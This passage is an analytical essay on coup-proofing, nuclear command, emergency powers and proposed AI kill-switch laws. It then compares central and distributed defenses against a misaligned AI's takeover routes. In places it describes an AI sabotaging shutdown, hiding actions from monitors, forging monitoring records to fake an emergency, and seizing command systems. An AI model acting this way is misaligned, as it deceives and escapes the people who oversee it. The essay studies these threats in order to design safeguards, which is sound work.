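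In this model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is never suffers a coup, although she sometimes keeps a weaker army to prevent one. Coups happen because generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do. If a ruler builds the army of strength 4 and the threat turns out to be only 1, the general overthrows her. If she keeps the army at 2.2 and the threat turns out to be 4, its chance of winning is 35 percent instead of 50. She can't simply ask the general, because a general who wants a bigger army has a reason to exaggerate the threat.

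*When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani 2016) finds that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. This gives McMahon and Slantchev's model some support, since a long war leaves little room for disagreement about the threat. But the risk may also fall because soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot.

Mali's army overthrew the government in March 2012, in the middle of a serious rebellion, and within two weeks the rebels had taken the main towns of the north. McMahon and Slantchev use Mali to show that a coup doesn't remove a state's enemies. But it also shows that soldiers may stage a coup even while those enemies are attacking, perhaps because they blame the government for losing.

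In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine points out that an army can also betray a ruler by declining to fight for him. He thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the old one. This weakens the argument that outside threats keep a general loyal, which assumes that he loses everything if the enemy wins.

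### The parts of coup-proofing

*Coup-proofing* means arranging armed forces so that they cannot easily overthrow the ruler. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) reviews the main methods and how they interfere with fighting.

| Method | How it hinders a coup | How it hinders fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rival forces, such as a palace guard or party militia | Plotters must defeat or win over troops they don't command | The rival forces take money and equipment from the regular army |
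| Split command and frequent rotation | No officer controls enough troops, or keeps them long enough to win their loyalty | Units struggle to act together under officers they barely know |
| Promotion for loyalty | Officers owe their careers to the ruler | Officers have less reason to become good at leading troops |
| Limits on joint training and communication | Plotters can't easily coordinate | Infantry, tanks and aircraft can't easily coordinate either |

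The last row shows the tradeoff most clearly, because a coup is a military operation. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that many of the skills that help an army win conventional wars would also help it seize power. She also thinks that even a pressing foreign threat may override a regime's fear of coups only slowly and partially, if at all. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler, in contrast, adjusts her army as soon as she learns of the threat.

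McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers promote bad officers on purpose. An army's resources cost the ruler money but a general's competence does not, so she does better to hire the ablest general she can find and give him a smaller army. She should pick him from a group that already benefits from her rule, since he then has less to gain from a coup. Choosing this way works only if the group contains able officers and the ruler can recognize them.

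The evidence that coup-proofing prevents coups is mixed. According to Sudduth, one quantitative study found that larger paramilitary forces relative to the regular army reduced both coup attempts and their success, but that the number of rival forces had no effect. Another found that attempts were least common when rulers divided their forces moderately. A state could therefore weaken its army and gain little protection against coups.

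### What the tests found

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) measured performance in military engagements between states by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed. The more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each one it killed.

*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) looked at who won, which is useful because an army can have a poor ratio and still win the war. It found that coup-proofing states were substantially less likely to win, even after accounting for regime type and material strength. States whose armies had a large role in internal security were also less likely to win.

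Narang and Talmadge also explain why earlier studies that counted recent coups could mislead. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991. A strong norm against military interference in politics had prevented coups in the United States, while Saddam Hussein had prevented them by purging anyone who might have been able to remove him. A count of recent coups would miss this difference between the two armies, which matters most for the tradeoff between capture and defense.

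These findings are still correlations. A ruler coup-proofs his army because he fears it, and the poor pay, ethnic divisions or lost wars that make officers disloyal can also make them fight badly. Some of the measured military weakness may therefore come from the conditions that produce coups rather than from coup-proofing.

How much coup-proofing weakens a state's defense may also depend on how much the ruler fears a coup at the time. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) examined authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing went with a considerably higher likelihood of civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but made no difference when it was low. Powell's explanation is that coup-proofed states often have excellent troops in the units that protect the ruler. A ruler who feels secure can send these troops against rebels, but one who fears a coup keeps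 them near the palace.

In *Trading Coups for Civil War* (2014), Powell applies a similar argument to Africa, where coups have become rarer but civil wars have continued. He argues that leaders there built up their defenses against coups and paid less attention to the regular armies that have to fight rebels.

### Vietnam, Iraq and Iran

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran. She looks at how each army promoted officers, trained, organized its command and handled information. She argues that regimes facing serious coup threats tend to choose practices that waste their military potential.

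North and South Vietnam make a useful comparison because they divided one country and fought each other. Ngo Dinh Diem, who ruled the South, survived an attempted coup in 1960 and kept close control over promotions and troop movements. He also discouraged his commanders from taking casualties, partly to preserve loyal troops for his own protection. At Ap Bac in January 1963, a much smaller communist force held off his soldiers despite their American helicopters and armored vehicles. Ten months later, his own generals overthrew and killed him, so coup-proofing had weakened his army without keeping him in power.

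North Vietnam's leaders had less to fear from their officers and relaxed their political controls. The long war against France that brought them to power may have helped. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that to win battles, rebel leaders must give their commanders real authority, and that the trust this creates makes it easier to share power with them afterwards. If so, a state can escape part of the guardianship dilemma, but only through a history that other states can't easily copy.

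Iraq is more informative because the same regime changed its practices during a war. When Saddam invaded Iran in 1980, many of his commanders owed their positions to their ties to the regime, and his army took more than a month to capture the border city of Khorramshahr. As Iraq's position worsened, he replaced unsuccessful commanders and gave the army more freedom. He also expanded the Republican Guard, which had mainly protected him, into an attacking force. In April 1988 the Iraqis retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days.

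That improvement fits the claim that coup-proofing had held Iraq back, but comparing the two battles is not a fair test because by 1988 Iran was exhausted, and Iraq had more weapons and used poison gas.

Researchers disagree about whether Saddam replaced his able generals with loyal ones once the threat was gone. McMahon and Slantchev interpret Talmadge's earlier work on Iraq as implying that he would. They traced the 27 men who served under Saddam in the high command in 1987 and 1988. Eleven kept the same position after the war and eight were promoted. Even if the regime purged the four whose fate is unknown, it kept 76 percent of those who were still alive.

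This is reasonable evidence that Saddam valued competent generals in peacetime. It doesn't show that he let them train their troops together or talk freely to one another, which were probably more dangerous to him. The Iraqi army's defeat in 1991 can't settle the question, because the American-led coalition was far stronger than Iran.

### Weapons that must always and never work

Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that rulers who have weakened their armies to guard against coups rely more on substitutes, including alliances and weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons need few soldiers, but whether those soldiers obey matters more than with any other weapon.

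Nuclear states face what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the *always/never problem*. As Narang (2020) summarizes it, a state needs its nuclear weapons always to be usable when it wants to use them, and never to be used otherwise. Under *assertive* control, only the top leaders can fire the weapons, for example because they hold the codes that unlock them. Under *delegative* control, lower commanders can fire the weapons on their own.

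Assertive control makes a failure to respond more likely, because an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may stop the whole country from fighting back. President Eisenhower reduced this risk in the 1950s by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

Delegating control of nuclear weapons raises the risk of unauthorized or mistaken use. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain had a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. By some accounts, he wanted to use it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that let lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make unintended escalation more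 likely, even if neither side has crossed a red line.

States don't have to make the choice once and for all. In the podcast *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, Narang argues that every nuclear state at some point hands over the physical ability to fire, with or without the authority to do so, and that states differ mainly in when.

They can also require several people to agree. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of killing or cutting off any one commander, and each commander has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding to fire. If these risks are independent, the rules compare as follows:

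| Who can fire | Able to respond to an attack | Wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 70% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 3% |
| Any two of three together | 78% | 0.03% |
| Only all three together | 34% | 0.0001% |

The two-of-three rule beats a single commander on both counts, so sharing authority doesn't always mean trading one kind of safety for the other. But the commanders need time and a working connection to agree, and the advantage against mistakes mostly disappears if the same false alarm can fool all of them.

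Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The letters would help if the government were destroyed but not if it were captured, because capture would give the commanders no reason to open them.

### From armies to whole societies

Coup-proofing divides soldiers among rival forces but usually leaves every important decision to the ruler. Commanders can't act together without him, and they have no independent authority if he falls. The measured harm that coup-proofing does to a state's defense is therefore poor evidence against distributed societies, whose parts do have independent authority.

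Coup-proofing also protects the ruler, whose interests may differ from the country's. A dictator who loses a province but stays in office may think that weakening his army was worthwhile. Sudduth cites research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes often face little punishment at home for military defeat.

Courts and local governments can resist capture without dividing the army. Brigades can still train together when a court has the power to declare a usurper's orders illegal or a governor can refuse to carry them out. The American army fought well in 1991 under a government with many independent courts and states. The drawbacks of such institutions are more likely to be bargaining and delay, as when Europe's federations were slower to adopt pandemic measures.

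The harm from restricting communication probably generalizes better. Before September 2001, American rules limited what the FBI's intelligence agents could share with its criminal investigators, partly to protect citizens from improper surveillance. The rules made the FBI harder to misuse but also hindered cooperation between the two groups, and many agents thought the rules were stricter than they were. In August 2001, the FBI kept a criminal investigator out of the search for one of the future hijackers.

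A society can avoid some of this weakness by letting its institutions share warnings freely while they keep the right to refuse orders. Such open communication would have been dangerous in Saddam's army, where officers could have used it to plot against him. It is less dangerous among hospitals, power companies and town councils, because none of them controls forces that could take over the country.

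Authority delegated in advance may also suit civil defense better than nuclear war. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* concludes that defenders in both nuclear and cyber conflict may need permission in advance because they have so little time to act. A power company that wrongly disconnects its computers from the internet can usually reconnect them the next day, so letting its staff act alone is much safer than delegating the use of nuclear weapons. But disconnecting a hospital or a water system can kill people, and an attacker who knows what triggers a shutdown could fake the signal and trick defenders into shutting down their own systems.

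## Can power be centralized only for an emergency?

The Roman Republic tried to get the benefits of a single commander without having one permanently. In ordinary times two consuls shared command, and either could block the other. In a crisis one of them could name a *dictator*, whom both consuls had to obey. He had to give up his power within six months. Dozens of men held the office over about three centuries, and as far as the surviving histories show, none used it to make himself ruler of Rome.

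### The Roman safeguards

The Roman Senate usually asked for a dictator, and a consul normally chose someone other than himself. By custom he did so at night and in silence, so Rome could have a new commander within a day. The consul appointed the dictator for a stated task, such as fighting a war or holding elections while the consuls were away. Custom required the dictator to resign when he finished the task, even if most of his six-month term remained. In the most famous story, from 458 BC, Cincinnatus left his farm, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. Livy wrote his account more than four centuries later, so much of it may be legend.

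The rule for appointing a dictator could fail when Rome most needed one. In 217 BC Hannibal's army destroyed a Roman force at Lake Trasimene and killed the consul who led it. The other consul was out of reach and couldn't name a dictator, so the voters elected Fabius Maximus themselves.

Rome stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. When Sulla revived the title 120 years later, he had already won a civil war and taken the city, and both consuls were dead. An assembly made him dictator with no time limit so that he could rewrite the laws. He had many of his opponents killed, changed the constitution and then retired voluntarily. Caesar also used an army to come to power. He first held the title for 11 days in 49 BC, to run elections. In 46 he took it for ten years, and in early 44 for life, shortly before senators murdered him.

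### Machiavelli's defense

Machiavelli defends the dictatorship in a chapter of his *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* titled *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*. He argues that the harm came from power that ambitious citizens took for themselves, not from power that Rome granted freely and within limits. He was answering writers who blamed the office because Caesar could not have made his usurpation look lawful without it. Machiavelli replies that a man with enough force will find a title, and that the title isn't what gives him force. Events after Caesar's death support him, since Mark Antony's law abolished the dictatorship and Augustus still became sole ruler.

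Machiavelli also thinks republics need an office of this kind, because their magistrates have to consult one another and ordinary business moves slowly. A republic with no lawful way to act fast must break its rules or risk ruin. Breaking them for a good purpose gets people used to it, and someone will later do it for a bad one.

The next chapter deals with an awkward case, the ten Decemvirs. The Romans freely elected them around 451 BC to write down the laws, and they became tyrants. Machiavelli explains that Rome had suspended the consuls and tribunes while the Decemvirs ruled, so nobody was left to restrain them. A dictator, by contrast, governed alongside consuls, tribunes and the Senate, who would all still be in office when his term ended. A time limit on power is much more useful if other people can enforce it.

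It also helped that early dictators led farmers who wanted to go home after the campaign. Sulla's soldiers had served under him for years and expected land from him, so they had reason to follow him against Rome.

### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Most modern constitutions have some version of the Roman idea. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) argues that a state of emergency is an ideal tool for a leader who wants to erode democratic institutions while appearing to respect the constitution. It uses data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to test whether democracies decline more often during emergencies. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 5 percent, it would be about 8 percent in an emergency.

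But a war, a wave of terrorism or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also be quicker to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison with a fever allows for this, since a fever can be a symptom of an illness and also make the patient worse.

Turkey's government declared an emergency in July 2016, after part of the army attempted a coup. Over the next two years it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and won a referendum that greatly strengthened the president. But it had been pressuring journalists and judges well before the coup attempt, so we can't tell how much of the country's democratic decline the emergency caused.

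*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might undermine a democracy, including through emergency powers. It notes that politicians often assert such a link without much theory or evidence. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does more harm by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics than through emergency powers. If so, an expiry date on an emergency declaration would remove only part of the danger, because the agencies and surveillance systems built during the emergency would remain.

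Emergency powers can also remove a society's other centers of power. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government used emergency measures in 2018 and 2019, and then a constitutional change, to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

### What constitutions hand over

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency*. These provisions set out who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, and who gains which powers. They vary considerably, and *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) scores them on six features and sorts them into six types. Governments use them often. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and half of the governments with such provisions used them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

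Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found in *Emergencies* that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. They had not expected this, and their preferred explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext for gaining power. Another possibility is that badly governed countries tend both to write generous emergency provisions and to cope badly with disasters. However, presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones, which gives some support to having one person in charge.

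Governments also declare emergencies that their constitutions don't allow. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13 percent. Unlawful declarations were more likely after political turmoil than natural disasters, and under autocratic governments than democratic ones. In a narrower analysis of 97 emergencies over domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution accepted more grounds for an emergency. Allowing more grounds therefore doesn't seem to keep governments within the law.

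An AI attack, like political turmoil, would be harder to recognize than a flood. Officials and companies could disagree for days about whether an AI system was out of control.

### Laws written for floods

American states already have emergency laws that a governor could apply to AI. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, pointed out that lawmakers wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but that the laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once they declare an emergency, many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

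Cato wants legislatures to narrow these powers before anyone uses them against AI. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved, not just public anxiety or a company's internal warning. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would have a fixed end date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

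Cato bases its argument for acting early mainly on the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the debate over the changes more partisan.

### The case for an off switch

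Other people worry more that no official could lawfully stop a dangerous system in time. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Reason, *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

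Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers for an order, including a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The secretary would consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and any order would have to be proportionate. A company might first have to limit access or switch off one capability. The company would carry out the order itself because the department would have no direct access to its servers.

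The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

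| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Secretary of homeland security | In the Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in January |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company that develops the system | Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on September 16 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee |

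News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy, the Senate bill's sponsor, deliberately left control of the kill switch with the companies. Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The third bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest and would ban superintelligence permanently. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the new department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative.

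WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but that there is no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

The federal government may already have a crude way to shut down AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic, an AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. His argument is a good reason to write a law, even for people who fear government control, because the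 government would still have this power without one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately, and far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified.

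### Checks before and after acting

Thierer's doubt about speed depends partly on when the checks happen, because a check delays the response only if officials must complete it before they act. Rome put few obstacles in the way of appointing a dictator and relied mostly on his short term to limit his power. Similarly, Cato's 14-day deadline for legislative approval doesn't delay action in the first hours.

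Cato's demand for objective findings, however, could delay an emergency response. Cato says that none of its reforms would prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis, but this is true only if the technical body can report very quickly or the governor may act before it does. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its own agents were doing in the summer of 2026, and an outside body would probably have been slower. The AI Kill Switch Act could cause a similar delay, because the secretary must determine that an incident has occurred and consult other officials before acting.

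If an attack could do most of its damage within hours, some powers would have to take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. American stock exchanges already have a rule like this. When the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and no official has to decide that there is a crisis.

The cost of false alarms depends heavily on how long each stop lasts. Suppose 50 large AI systems have automatic breakers, and each breaker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. (These numbers are invented.) The expected number of false alarms per year is

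50 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 18

If each one stops a system for six hours, the 50 systems together lose about 110 hours a year, or 0.025 percent of their running time. With two-week stops, they lose about 6,100 hours, or 1.4 percent. Automatic powers are therefore much easier to accept if they can start only a short pause and people decide on any longer measures.

### Faking the emergency

Anyone who captures an emergency power that is kept ready can use it immediately. An off switch is less useful to a captor than an army, because it can stop machines but can't give them new orders. But a misaligned AI could use one to disable the systems that defenders rely on, such as the AI agents that helped Hugging Face analyze the attack on its network.

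Someone trying to seize power may also invent the emergency. In the sixth century BC, according to Herodotus, the Athenian politician Peisistratus wounded himself and his mules, drove into the marketplace and claimed that his enemies had attacked him. The Athenians voted him a bodyguard, which he used to seize the Acropolis. A real event can also provide the pretext. Most historians think that one man, acting alone, set fire to the German parliament building in February 1933. The next day, at the request of Hitler's cabinet, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties until the Nazi regime fell.

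An AI system could fake an emergency without hurting anyone, by forging monitoring records that match a published trigger.

### Keys, clocks and local switches

Requiring several people to agree takes time, as it does with nuclear weapons. For an off switch, the law could avoid most of that delay by letting one official start a short pause and requiring more officials to agree before it is extended. Suppose five independent offices each hold a key. Each has a 60 percent chance of being able to act on a real attack within an hour, and a 5 percent chance of falling for a false alarm or already being under the attacker's control.

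| Keys required | Chance of a timely response to a real attack | Chance of a wrongful order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99% | 23% |
| Any three of five | 68% | 0.1% |

Requiring only one key makes a wrongful order too likely for a two-week shutdown, but it could work for a six-hour pause while the other offices review the evidence and decide whether to turn their own keys. The law would have to stop the five offices from ordering consecutive pauses, or an attacker with a single key could keep a system off indefinitely. The offices would also need separate sources of information to count as independent.

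Automatic expiry works well against a captor who needs time, as Caesar did, but does little against one who can do permanent harm before the first deadline. Letting a shutdown order lapse on a fixed date can also be dangerous, because the rogue AI system may come back on while investigators are still working out what went wrong. A safer rule would end the government's emergency powers automatically but keep a suspect AI system off until someone independent had approved restarting it.

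If the staff of a hospital or power company may cut its network connections themselves, they can act without waiting for the central government to declare an emergency. Someone who captures one local switch can shut down only one organization. The central government could be allowed to order disconnections but not to forbid them or order anyone to reconnect. Whoever captured it could then still cause a great deal of disruption, but could not force defenders to stay connected.

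Cutting connections locally doesn't stop the attack at its source, and a central order may not reach every copy of the AI. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centers, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." A central off switch is therefore most useful while a system runs only on computers that its developer controls, which may be before anyone is sure there is an emergency.

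## How do central and distributed defense compare against different AI attacks?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what it would take to be able to stop a dangerous technology anywhere in the world, but doesn't say whether having that ability would be worth the drawbacks. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make people safer without relying on a central authority to protect them.

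### Bostrom's case for being able to stop everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial and some have done harm, but none has destroyed the civilization that made it. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

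He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Small risks add up quickly when many people can each cause a disaster. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each AI developer has a 1 percent chance per year of releasing a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is then about 10 percent with ten independent developers and about 63 percent with a hundred.

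Persuading most people to behave better doesn't solve this. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or a million. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 1 to 1 million. If one person in a million is willing, there are about 8,000 worldwide, and the chance that they are enough is

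log₁₀(8,000) / 6 ≈ 65 percent

With 4,000 people, it is still 60 percent.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong global governance. He imagines a version of this policing in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He also thinks governments couldn't safely wait for a clear danger before building it, because construction would take years and they might have only hours or days of warning.

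In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end for good. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. The paper deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against policing and global governance, so it gives a reason to want them but doesn't show that a society should build them.

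The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). According to a summary of that response, he doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question.

His argument applies better before a misaligned AI exists than afterwards. A world authority could stop a careless developer from building one. But once such an AI was loose, a worldwide surveillance system that ran on AI software would be one of the most valuable things it could seize.

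### Buterin's case for protection without a guardian

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin criticizes plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that things turn out well. He would rather speed up technologies that favor defense over attack, especially those that work without a large central organization. His favorite example is Switzerland. Its cantons hold a great deal of power, which he thinks they have kept partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. Clean indoor air, fast vaccines and secure software could give other people some of the same protection.

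In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin adds that the center is often itself a source of risk. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. This was an error, not a result of capture, but a trusted center can spread its errors widely. Buterin also accepts part of Bostrom's worry. Where attack is easier than defense, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a protector who takes power permanently.

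His position therefore depends on defense becoming easier. Bostrom thinks that for some technologies, destruction may keep its advantage over defense however far science advances. Both could be right about different technologies.

Buterin applied his argument to AI takeover in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though medicine in the scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029. He wants to put more effort into protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less into hunting attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a top-down defense and use it to attack.

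Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and answered it in the comments. Like Buterin, he prefers armor where it is possible, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't put everyone in body armor. Buterin had made the same concession about body armor in 2023. Kokotajlo also agrees that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward, and he wants countries to coordinate AI development without creating a single ruler.

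More recently, Buterin has been interested in coordination as well as protection. The interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that help people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom, whereas mountains only help people stay safe.

### Four routes for an attacker

Which defense works better depends on what the AI is trying to do. The table describes four broad routes, which an AI could combine.

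| Route | What the AI needs | What one center can do | What many centers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing command systems | Control of the channel for orders, and an apparatus that obeys it | Concentrate its best protection on that channel | Refuse the orders and carry on without the center |
| Attacking infrastructure or health from outside | A weakness that many places share, or the strength to hit many places | Require protection everywhere and send help where it is needed | Protect themselves without waiting, and keep working when others fail |
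| Bargaining with or persuading factions | People who have something useful to give and will give it | Forbid separate deals, and make promises that bind everyone | Limit what any one deal can deliver |
| Gathering resources unnoticed | Money, computing power and time | Add up purchases that look small one by one | Notice odd behavior close to where it happens |

### When orders no longer pass through people

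An AI that took over a government's command systems would be in roughly the same position as Pizarro after he seized Atahualpa. A single center can guard those systems very well, but if its defenses fail, the only remaining defense may be people's willingness to refuse orders.

That willingness is part of a wider protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People influence governments and economies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and economies depend on them. Even history's cruelest regimes could collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

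AI could remove the need for people in much more than the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on people's work, would have little incentive to represent its citizens. A captor of such a state would need those citizens even less. A misaligned AI that controlled automated factories, tax offices and police would lack the reason Pizarro and Frederick the Great had for keeping conquered people alive and working.

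Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten people, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If software that always obeys replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 percent. Developers could train the software to refuse unlawful orders too. But if the same model does all eight jobs and refuses 20 percent of such orders, its eight copies will probably refuse or obey together. If they do, they add only one independent check, and the order gets through about 51 percent of the time.

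Distributing authority doesn't necessarily preserve this protection. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep people closely in charge will lose business to those that don't, so a thousand independent organizations could all automate for the same reason. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that seem likely to be automated soon. Spare centers might then have nobody able to run them. A central government could require every organization to keep people in certain posts, although companies that profit from automation would have the money to lobby against such a rule.

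For now, most AI agents in British finance still leave the final decision to a person.

In the comments on Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden suggests that several companies could supply the AI for different automated military units, so that no single system would control them all. This resembles coup-proofing, and it might likewise make it harder for the units to fight together. Finnveden worries that all the systems could turn out to be misaligned and work together.

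How well a society resists this route depends mostly on whether the people and machines that carry out orders can refuse them independently. If they can, having many centers protects the society well, but otherwise local offices may obey a captor as readily as a national office would.

### How much protection is enough?

Buterin's ideas are most convincing for outside attacks on health and infrastructure, because much of the protection he wants works without anyone giving orders. In *My response to AI 2027*, he estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

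In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects roughly 15 others. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.83, and an outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average.

The difficulty is coverage. Suppose these measures protect only 80 percent of the contacts through which measles spreads. Each case then infects

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0.83 ≈ 3.7 others

and the outbreak keeps growing. Coverage would have to reach about 99 percent to stop it. For a disease in which each person infects three others, 80 percent would be plenty. Voluntary protection could therefore stop many natural diseases, but a very contagious one would require something close to a universal program. An attacker who designed the disease would also try to make the measures work less well than they do against existing ones.

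A central government is useful here even to people who distrust it. It could require air filters in the building code, and the filters would keep working if someone later captured the government. *d/acc* proposes a liability rule, which would need less direct control. Owners would be liable if an AI took over their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, so hospitals and power companies would have a strong reason to improve their security in advance.

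Buterin also thinks defenders will eventually have a large advantage in software, because if everyone has AI that finds flaws, developers can fix most of them before release. He admits that this is more hopeful than the usual view of security experts, and that in the short term, if only an attacker had such an AI, they would find many flaws. Whether defenders survive that period probably depends on how soon they get the same tools.

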